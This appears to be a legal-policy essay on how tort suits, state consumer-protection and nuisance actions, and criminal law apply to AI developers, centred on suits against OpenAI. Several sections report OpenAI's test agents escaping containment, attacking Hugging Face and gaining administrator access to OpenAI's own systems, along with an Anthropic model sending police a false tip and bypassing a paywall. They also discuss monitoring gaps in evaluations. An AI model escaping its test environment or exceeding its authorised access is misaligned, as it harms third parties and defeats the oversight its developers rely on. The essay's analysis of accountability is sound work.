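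None of the three hypotheticals describes the suicide cases, in which the chatbot kept a user company, roughly as its makers had designed it to. The hypotheticals concern frontier risks and weren't meant to cover everything. But the omission suggests how hard it is to guess which harms will arrive first, which is a point in favour of a general duty of care over a list of specific rules.

### What companies changed before any judgment

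The best evidence that lawsuits make AI safer is what companies did while the cases were still pending.

OpenAI published a plan for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and it launched parental controls about a month later. Character.AI went further by banning users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It announced the ban in October 2025, five months after losing most of its motion to dismiss *Garcia*, and the ban took full effect in late November. No court had ordered this change, which was costly for a company with many teenage users. In February 2026 OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although it said few people still used the model.

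The lawsuits were not the only pressure for these changes. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. But the families' lawsuits led to many of those news reports, and probably to some of the regulators' questions. Litigation probably sped these changes up, but nobody can say by how much.

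A private suit can occasionally prevent an injury directly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI had suspended his account, and within about a week of the suit a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Most regulators would have taken longer. But she could ask for the order only because she knew whom she feared and which product he used.

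These changes weaken the complaint that courts are too slow. OpenAI and Character.AI responded within months, long before any verdict. But both companies acted after people had died, and the fixes cost little compared with training a frontier model. Nobody has yet shown that a lawsuit made a developer delay a powerful new model or spend heavily on containing one.

### Documents, settlements and missing plaintiffs

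Private suits have dealt with a wide range of harms that no legislature had listed. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a mother's proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data, along with the *Gates* case and three other new suits. Each jury can consider what a careful company would have done with that model and that user, without needing a rule written in advance.

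Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, because there are so many of them. This is true, but a rich defendant can influence the law in other ways. It can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so that the precedents gradually favour it. It can also lobby for a statute that limits liability, as Section 230 does for online platforms.

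A lawsuit can also uncover things that a company would never publish. If a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can demand internal emails and test results and question employees under oath. The documents a developer publishes under SB 53 are mostly ones it wrote for that purpose, so a plaintiff's lawyer may see much more than the public does. This is perhaps the biggest advantage of private suits over disclosure laws. It also means that judges' early rulings matter a lot in practice, since a company that gets a case dismissed in the first year may never have to hand over anything.

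Settlements undo some of this. Parties settle the great majority of viable tort claims, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and companies often insist on confidentiality. *Garcia* was the most advanced case against an AI company, but it settled without a finding on whether the chatbot was defective or an appeal, so the next court has little to rely on. It is hard to blame a grieving parent for settling, since the parent would bear the burden of continuing the case and a public ruling would mostly benefit strangers.

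The Los Angeles litigation suggests how long such a ruling takes. The lead case dates from 2022. In October 2023 the judge decided which claims could go ahead, and the first verdict came in March 2026, with appeals still to come. If the ChatGPT cases move at the same speed, a jury will first rule on GPT-4o in about 2029, at least three years after OpenAI withdrew it. The ruling would still be useful as a statement of what companies owe their users, but it might offer almost no guidance on how to design the products OpenAI is selling by then safely.

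The most serious limit is that somebody has to be able to sue. The families of people who died can easily find lawyers; AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes firms that advertise for them. But diffuse harms rarely produce a plaintiff, and neither do near misses, such as a model that almost escapes. Even institutions with large, measurable costs can have trouble suing. American school districts sued social media companies over what they had spent on their students' mental health, and in 2024 a Los Angeles court dismissed their claims, reasoning that the students, not the districts, had suffered the injury. A federal judge was more receptive to similar claims later that year. State attorneys general, by contrast, can often sue without an injured client.

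## State lawsuits under consumer-protection and nuisance law

Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, indicated that it wouldn't sue. On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI instead, because its founder thought it important that "somebody do it", according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The group, which isn't aware of having been hacked itself, wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission.

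That may defeat its case, which relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the UCL have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. An organisation can sometimes count what it spent fighting the practice as a loss, but OpenAI will probably contest this. The UCL lets California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sue on behalf of the public even if nobody has lost anything.

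### From subpoena to court order

An attorney general usually starts with an investigative subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony before any lawsuit. A private plaintiff normally has to sue before demanding such evidence. If a company resists a subpoena, the state has to ask a judge to enforce it. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026).

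If the attorney general decides to sue, the complaint sets out the alleged facts and violations of law. The state doesn't need a client. In Florida's suit against OpenAI, for example, the attorney general simply states that his office has determined that the suit serves the public interest.

A court that agrees with the state can impose civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government even if no one can prove a loss. It can make the company return money to customers or surrender its profits from the misconduct. It can also issue an injunction, which works like a regulation that applies to a single company, because a company that disobeys it is in contempt of court and faces further fines.

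### What the state has to prove

The UCL prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state only has to prove one of the three.

- A practice is *fraudulent* if it is likely to deceive members of the public. Despite the name, the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the statement and lost money.
- A practice is *unlawful* if it breaks some other law. The nonprofit's suit uses this route to enforce a California statute against computer hacking.
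- *Unfair* is harder to pin down. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy that the legislature has already written into law.

Other states have similar consumer-protection laws, usually against "unfair or deceptive" practices.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. In California, it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The interference must also be substantial, and the harm must outweigh the social value of the defendant's conduct. A judge can order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to clean it up. Courts can stop a nuisance that hasn't happened yet, but they generally want evidence that it is likely, not merely possible.

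States have used this old doctrine against whole industries, with mixed results in court:

| Litigation | What courts did with the nuisance claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 1990s | A federal court in Texas rejected it in 1997 | The largest companies settled with the states in 1998, before any trial court's acceptance of the theory could reach a final appeal |
| Lead paint, Rhode Island | A jury accepted it in 2006; the state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 2008 | The manufacturers on trial owed nothing |
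| Lead paint, California | A judge ordered $1.15 billion for clean-up in 2014; an appeals court upheld liability in 2017, but only for older houses | $305 million settlement in 2019 |
| Opioids, Oklahoma | A judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019; the state's supreme court overturned the order in 2021 | The company owed nothing under the ruling |
| Opioids, nationwide | Courts disagreed | Companies agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements |

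The courts that rejected these claims did so mostly because the companies lacked control over the source of the harm. The paint companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children in Rhode Island, and Johnson & Johnson didn't control what patients did with its drugs. California's appeals court, however, found it enough that paint companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

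This record is more encouraging for a suit over escaped agents than for one over ChatGPT's conversations. OpenAI ran the models, the computers and the test when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can hardly argue that the danger had left its control. A state's suit blaming ChatGPT for a user's violence would be much more like the opioid cases.

Companies often settle nuisance suits they might have won on appeal, because the sums at stake are so large. The settlements can also impose rules that no legislature passed. The tobacco companies gave up billboards and cartoon characters, and the three largest opioid distributors agreed to pay for an independent system to track suspicious orders. But California's lead paint case took 19 years, and by the time the distributors settled, more than half a million Americans had died of opioid overdoses.

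### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco for unfair competition and public nuisance.

The **unfair competition** claim is partly about what OpenAI told the public. According to the complaint, the company assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed from its experimental models the safeguards it puts on released ones and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also says that agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, and that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

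OpenAI's own words may be the best evidence for the state. KPBS reports that after the attack the company admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways that its researchers considered important. This suggests that some people at OpenAI knew of a better precaution that the company hadn't adopted. To prove deception, however, the state has to show that particular statements were misleading. To take two invented examples, a promise to test models "in a fully isolated environment" would be false if the environment had a hole in it, while a promise to "take security seriously" is probably too vague to be false. Suits like this one therefore give companies another reason to promise less, although SB 53 prevents a large developer from saying nothing.

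In its public nuisance claim, the state argues that the damage careless testing could do to companies, public bodies and anyone online outweighs the value of such testing to society, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI can reply that testing a model's hacking skills is a safety measure, since nobody can guard against an ability nobody has measured. That is a good defence of testing in general but a weaker one of this test, because OpenAI could presumably have learned the same things in a more secure environment with somebody watching the alerts.

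The complaint repeatedly describes OpenAI as acting "knowingly" and testing models "it knew to be dangerous". This language fits the lead paint ruling, which depended on what the manufacturers knew. OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the state says go back nearly a decade, help to prove that the company knew of the danger.

The hardest part of the state's nuisance claim will probably be showing interference with a right the public shares. Breaking into one company's private code repositories is more like burglary than like blocking a road. Bonta answers that any system connected to the internet could be next, and his best support is OpenAI's admission that it lost control on 80 or more occasions. If most of those incidents turn out to be trivial, the nuisance claim will be much weaker.

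The complaint makes no claim under SB 53, the transparency law. Its title page cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. By contrast, the California Attorney General named specific gun statutes alongside the UCL in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, a suit over computer code for 3D-printed guns. California could still argue that a breach of SB 53 makes a practice "unlawful" under the UCL. The state accuses OpenAI of ignoring its "own internal policies", which sounds close to what SB 53 forbids, but the act covers only the published framework on catastrophic risk.

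California's main case against a frontier developer apparently rests on a general business law and an 1872 nuisance statute, not on SB 53, the act the state wrote for such companies. This gives some support to the view that existing law is flexible enough. It reflects less well on SB 53, although the state did draw on OpenAI's own published reports for its facts.

The facts support OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out, though this isn't much of a legal defence, because other companies' violations wouldn't excuse its own. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the UCL. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.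 The nonprofits want only an injunction, since only public officials can seek civil penalties under the UCL.

OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it until the company describes the other incidents.

### What the penalty would come to

California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be $200,000, or $400,000 if both named defendants had to pay. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer under SB 53, takes in $200,000 in about three and a half hours. The maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

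Courts don't have to count that way, however, and the method matters far more than the $2,500:

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum for one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the Hugging Face attack | about 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each Californian who read a misleading safety claim (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

In a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted individual misleading communications, such as brochures, as violations of the UCL and a companion law on false advertising. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of $302 million, based on about 242,000 violations at $1,250 each. Judges set the amount partly according to how serious the conduct was and what the company can afford, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines, so a penalty in the billions is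 unlikely, though one well above $200,000 is quite possible.

Only the deception claim can easily lead to a very large penalty, because a misleading statement can reach millions of people. The penalty therefore depends more on what OpenAI said about its tests than on how dangerously it ran them. A developer that tested its models just as carelessly but said little about its testing would risk a much smaller penalty.

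Making OpenAI surrender profits may not add much, since it would be hard to work out what the company earned from a test that went wrong. The more important remedy is an injunction requiring proper monitoring and secure test environments, which California is seeking, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because the state can demand internal documents during the case. Those documents may stay private if the parties settle.

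California also has reasons to settle. It attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it in deals linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August study cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. That money has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general might get little credit for winning an order that drove frontier research out of the state.

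### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and it also named Sam Altman personally. Its ten counts comprise four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for products liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. The suit is mainly about what ChatGPT does to its users, especially children. (Florida also has a separate criminal investigation.)

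On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, went much further and filed a motion for a temporary injunction. It would bar OpenAI from developing any AI models "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. The order would also keep ChatGPT away from minors in Florida and stop OpenAI from presenting it as having human attributes. Bloomberg Law read the motion as a demand for prior authorization of new models, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. Granting it would amount to pre-emptive regulation by a court, since Uthmeier is asking the judge to create the approval power a regulator would have.

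He argues in his motion that OpenAI's leaders themselves asked the government "to tie them to the mast". But OpenAI says it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling. The Wall Street Journal's *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes the September motion but mentions no ruling on it.

Florida will find it hard to win the ban on new models. Before granting a temporary injunction, a court generally asks whether the state will probably win its case, whether waiting would cause harm that money can't repair, and whether the order serves the public. It also tries to match the scope of the order to the wrong. Florida has alleged that an existing chatbot hurts Floridians, which might justify limits on that chatbot in Florida. The same allegation is a much weaker reason to stop engineers in San Francisco from training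 a model that nobody in Florida has used.

Three days before the motion, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models, saying it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI can argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary. Florida can answer that OpenAI could end a voluntary pause whenever it likes and would be the only judge of whether the new safeguards were good enough. I think Florida has the stronger argument about the pause, but that argument doesn't resolve the mismatch between the chatbot claims and a ban on development.

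### The other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They say OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they bring both consumer-protection and nuisance claims. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards. British Columbia has sued OpenAI as well, over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting.

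The consumer-protection claims are a serious financial threat. The same approach has already won $942 million from Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and Florida and New Mexico turned down a share of an $18 billion settlement with Meta over child safety. Sums this large could change how a company designs products for teenagers. A state can also combine into one claim small losses that no individual would sue over.

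The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an industry-wide investigation since the Hugging Face attack, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. The FTC can act before anyone is injured, because federal law covers practices that are likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. But it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so it typically negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. Orders against several developers at once would at least address OpenAI's objection about being singled out.

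### One judge as the regulator

The injunctions that California and Florida want would combine the two sides of the dispute over AI governance, litigation and regulation, by using a lawsuit to impose a safety rule. If the San Francisco court ordered OpenAI to run no more hacking tests unless the test computers had no route to the internet and a person reviewed every alert within an hour, those conditions would apply to every future test, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

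A state can also get such an order fairly early. California's Supreme Court held in 1983 that when a statute authorizes an injunction and the government will probably win, courts should presume that the public has more to lose than the defendant. The defendant then has to show that the order would do it grave harm. The state still needs evidence of an actual or likely violation. The Hugging Face attack provided that evidence without killing anyone, but the next kind of accident may cause deaths.

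The judge would also have to decide technical questions that specialists disagree about, such as how much isolation is enough and whether another AI model can do the monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on AI systems to watch the models they test. An order requiring human reviewers could therefore change how the whole company works. The judge would hear from experts chosen by the two sides and could appoint a neutral one, but wouldn't have an agency's permanent staff or public comment process. If the order went out of date in six months, someone would have to go back to court to change it.

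An injunction would also bind only OpenAI. Rivals might copy the precautions to avoid being sued, or they might run cheaper tests and gain on OpenAI. Ten American states are already suing, so OpenAI could face several injunctions over the same model. Companies that complain about having to follow 50 different state laws may find conflicting injunctions worse. If California allowed training with better monitoring while Florida required an outsider's approval first, OpenAI would have to satisfy Florida, and a judge in one rural Florida county would set the rule for the whole country.

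Bonta evidently doesn't think lawsuits are enough. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 he joined other attorneys general in urging Congress to immediately regulate large AI models and their developers. He sued OpenAI two months later, which is consistent with that request because a prosecutor has to use the law that exists. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, said of federal legislation that "we are not going to hold our breath". OpenAI keeps asking for standards that cover every developer, which a lawsuit against OpenAI can't provide.

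## Criminal law against users and developers

Criminal law can deter people who couldn't pay damages in a civil suit, because they can still be sent to prison. Police can also act before anyone is hurt, by arresting someone who is planning a crime. In AI cases, the defendant could be the person who misused a model or the company that developed it, though the company is much harder to convict.

### People who use AI to commit crimes

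Most harmful uses of AI were crimes long before chatbots existed. Federal wire fraud law covers schemes to cheat people out of money or property by phone or internet, whether the swindler uses his own voice or a cloned one. The 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits breaking into computers. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that getting help from a chatbot changes a user's guilt no more than getting help from a human accomplice would. Prosecutors still have to prove what the user did and intended.

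Courts in several countries have convicted people under laws of this kind:

- *Abuse imagery.* David Tatum, a child psychiatrist in North Carolina, used a web application to turn ordinary photos of girls into sexual images. A federal jury convicted him of producing, transporting and possessing child pornography, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to 40 years. He had also secretly filmed a minor, so the AI images explain only part of the sentence.
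- *Malware.* Ryuki Hayashi, a Japanese man with no technical training, used chatbots to help him write malicious software. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted him of creating a computer virus and gave him a suspended sentence of three years.
- *Planned violence.* Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A chatbot companion had encouraged him. He pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, making a threat to kill and possessing an offensive weapon, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

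Old laws don't always fit the misuse of AI well. In January 2024 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a recorded call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Kramer admitted arranging the call, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He had argued, in part, that the primary wasn't a real election because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned it.

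New criminal statutes are most useful where existing law leaves a gap. A fake nude picture of an adult usually isn't fraud, for example, and until 2025 no federal criminal law clearly covered publishing one. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed that May, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act criminalizes publishing, so a company doesn't violate it merely because its model generated such an image.

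AI can also make a crime easier to prove, because chats often show what somebody was planning and why. Jack Campbell, the state attorney prosecuting the man accused of the Florida State University shooting, said that chatbot records often help investigators understand a suspect's thinking, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. In a pending federal case, prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder in the company's executive conference room. Their evidence includes questions about concealing a recorder, sent to a chatbot from his spouse's account, as Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports. But a criminal who runs a model on his own computer leaves no such record with a company.

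### Offenders whom the law can't catch or frighten

In a 2013 review of research on deterrence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence. For some AI crimes, that likelihood is very low. In early 2024, thieves used fake video of executives at Arup, an engineering firm, to persuade an employee in Hong Kong to send them about $25 million. No court appears to have convicted anyone for it.

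State-backed offenders are even harder to bring to trial. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, but American authorities can't easily arrest people working for their own government. The United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, and none of them has stood trial.

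Some offenders can be caught but don't care enough about punishment to be deterred. Hours before the Florida State shooting, the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT whether Florida had a maximum-security prison and whether most school shooters are convicted, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). If he did it, as prosecutors allege, he thought about prison and went ahead. The chat records also contain questions about suicide, and a person who expects to die has even less reason to fear a trial. This matters most for mass-casualty attacks, since one undeterred person with a pathogen might be enough to cause one.

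### The developer's state of mind

Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Most federal crimes require that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning he was aware of the facts that made his conduct criminal. Some require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Negligence usually isn't enough. The prosecutor also has to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt.

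Recklessness is the most realistic basis for prosecuting a company whose product caused unintended harm, but juries and prosecutors have been reluctant to apply it to new technology. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a burning Pinto, arguing that its executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and chose to save money. The jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, as Just Security recounts. They instead charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service. If an AI agent escapes, the person responsible for monitoring alerts could similarly be charged instead of the company.

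Prosecutors have a better precedent in the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of her building. The dogs had previously been out of control or threatened people and other animals about 30 times, and Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle them. A California jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The state's supreme court later explained that this crime requires a defendant to be aware that their conduct endangers somebody's life.

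OpenAI allegedly admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a record somewhat like Knoller's. A company with that record can hardly claim it didn't know the next test might go wrong. But no public evidence suggests that those incidents put anyone's life at risk, so they fall short of what the court required. The same record would be far more damaging if a later agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died.

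A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' mental states to it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a corporation is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An appeals court went further in 1987 and let a jury combine what several employees of a bank knew. This helps to prove what a company knew, but it is hard to establish intent by combining what different people separately had in mind.

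Just Security suggests that courts might eventually treat an AI agent like an employee. A tribunal in British Columbia took a small step in that direction in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own mistakes. But that was a civil dispute about a fare and didn't involve intent. Even if a criminal court accepted the analogy, it would fit the Hugging Face attack badly, because tricking OpenAI's own test is hard to see as acting for an employer's benefit.

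### Aiding and abetting after *Twitter v. Taamneh*

When a user commits a crime, prosecutors could try to convict the developer of helping. Under federal law, they would have to prove that the developer did something that furthered the crime and intended the crime to succeed.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) shows how demanding that is. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, saying that aiding and abetting takes "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" and that providing a service to everyone, including terrorists, isn't enough. The case was civil, but the court drew on criminal law, and prosecutors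 also have a heavier burden of proof.

Two prosecutions suggest when a company becomes criminally liable for helping its users commit crimes. Backpage, a website for classified ads, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted others. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated government warnings, but it treated them like any other customer. The Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. A rival, UPS, had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. Just Security draws three questions from the comparison: how detailed the help was, whether it was useful mainly to criminals, and whether the company built its business around them.

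The case against the developer of a general chatbot would be weak on the last two questions. On the first, a chatbot differs from FedEx and Twitter because it can write detailed advice for a particular user. But that is evidence of intent only if someone at the company meant the model to help criminals, and usually no employee has seen the conversation. An app designed and sold to make fake nude pictures of classmates would be much closer to Backpage. So this part of criminal law can reach developers that set out to serve criminals, but it does little about frontier developers that are merely careless.

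The federal government doesn't seem eager to test how far criminal liability extends to developers. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about cryptocurrency, but he added that the law is the same for every technology.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is testing whether an AI developer can be held criminally liable for a user's crime. Attorney General Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI in early April 2026, before the state's civil suit, and later made it a criminal one. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "we would be charging them with murder". Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal, according to Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect*.

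According to WLRN, ChatGPT told Ikner that the student union was busiest between 11:30 and 1:30 and, three minutes before the shooting began at 11:57, explained how to take the safety off his shotgun. In other reported messages, Ikner asked how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT didn't encourage violence and gave factual answers that people could find elsewhere. It also said it had found the account after the shooting and passed the information to the police. State prosecutors have subpoenaed OpenAI's internal policies, training materials and records on handling threats.

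Uthmeier's comparison with a person helps him less than it seems to. A shop assistant who explains a safety catch to a customer isn't a murderer if he doesn't know what the customer is planning. A human who had read the whole conversation might well have guessed the plan, but Florida would need to show that somebody at OpenAI guessed it and wanted the attack to succeed. Uthmeier also said he would look at who "should have done more". That is closer to manslaughter by culpable negligence, which in Florida doesn't require intent to kill but does require something much worse than ordinary carelessness.

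OpenAI knew more in the Canadian case. It banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack but didn't alert the police. This may matter a great deal in the civil suits, but in American criminal law, failing to report a threat is generally not a crime, and it isn't the same as wanting the threat carried out.

Florida has announced no charges against OpenAI. The investigation was still under way on 8 September (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). That day Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, which suggests he isn't confident the existing law is enough.

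### When an agent breaks in unbidden

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would clearly have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if a person had done it, but that the question is more complex when the intruder is an autonomous agent. This is because the act's main offences require that somebody *intentionally* accessed a computer without permission, or *knowingly* sent code and meant it to do damage. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but only inside a test it believed was isolated.

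Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, think one part of the CFAA could still apply because it covers anyone who "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to test a model's hacking abilities with reduced safeguards and an indirect connection to the outside world. But the offence also requires the defendant to have intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, so recklessness about the damage isn't enough. If a shooting club builds its wall too low and a bullet hits a neighbour's house, the club may have been reckless, but it didn't intend to shoot at the house.

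The precedents don't solve this problem. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab". In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He didn't intend the crashes, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he intended the program to get into the computers. He also released the worm on purpose, so it didn't really escape. Cohen and colleagues also cite a case in which a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a faulty remote update, but Porsche deliberately sent that update to the car.

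The CFAA is a better fit for agents that do what their makers want. Wu, a former corporate lawyer, describes one such case in a Harvard law journal's online digest. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. That was also a civil case, but the company's intention was much easier to establish because the agent was working as designed.

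A prosecution of OpenAI would therefore depend on what its employees knew during the attack. If an employee saw that the agents were inside another company's computers and let them continue, the access would begin to look intentional. Senator Josh Hawley has alleged roughly this, writing that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway". But the outside investigators didn't determine when OpenAI learned of the unauthorised activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

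The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that by 13 May the agents had taken over two users' accounts at Hugging Face and sent its servers oddly formatted files, apparently to look for weaknesses. If everyone missed these warning signs, that is evidence of carelessness, but it could be evidence of a crime if somebody understood and ignored them.

This gives companies an incentive not to look too closely. The law limits that incentive by treating people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but a company with too few people watching its alerts isn't necessarily doing that. However, Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their risk assessment before they reduce any safeguard, because the record can help defend against a charge of recklessness. If companies follow that advice, the threat of prosecution will have done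 some good without a trial.

British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, argues that the attack raises the question of whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm.

### Criminal investigations of the 2026 attacks

Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it detected the intrusion, according to Above the Law, a legal news site. The FBI declined to comment that month (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). No federal authority appears to have announced a criminal investigation of any developer over the agent incidents since then. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* described the Federal Trade Commission's civil inquiry as the first official American enforcement action on rogue agents. Federal prosecutors could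 be conducting a secret criminal investigation, since they often say nothing until they bring charges.

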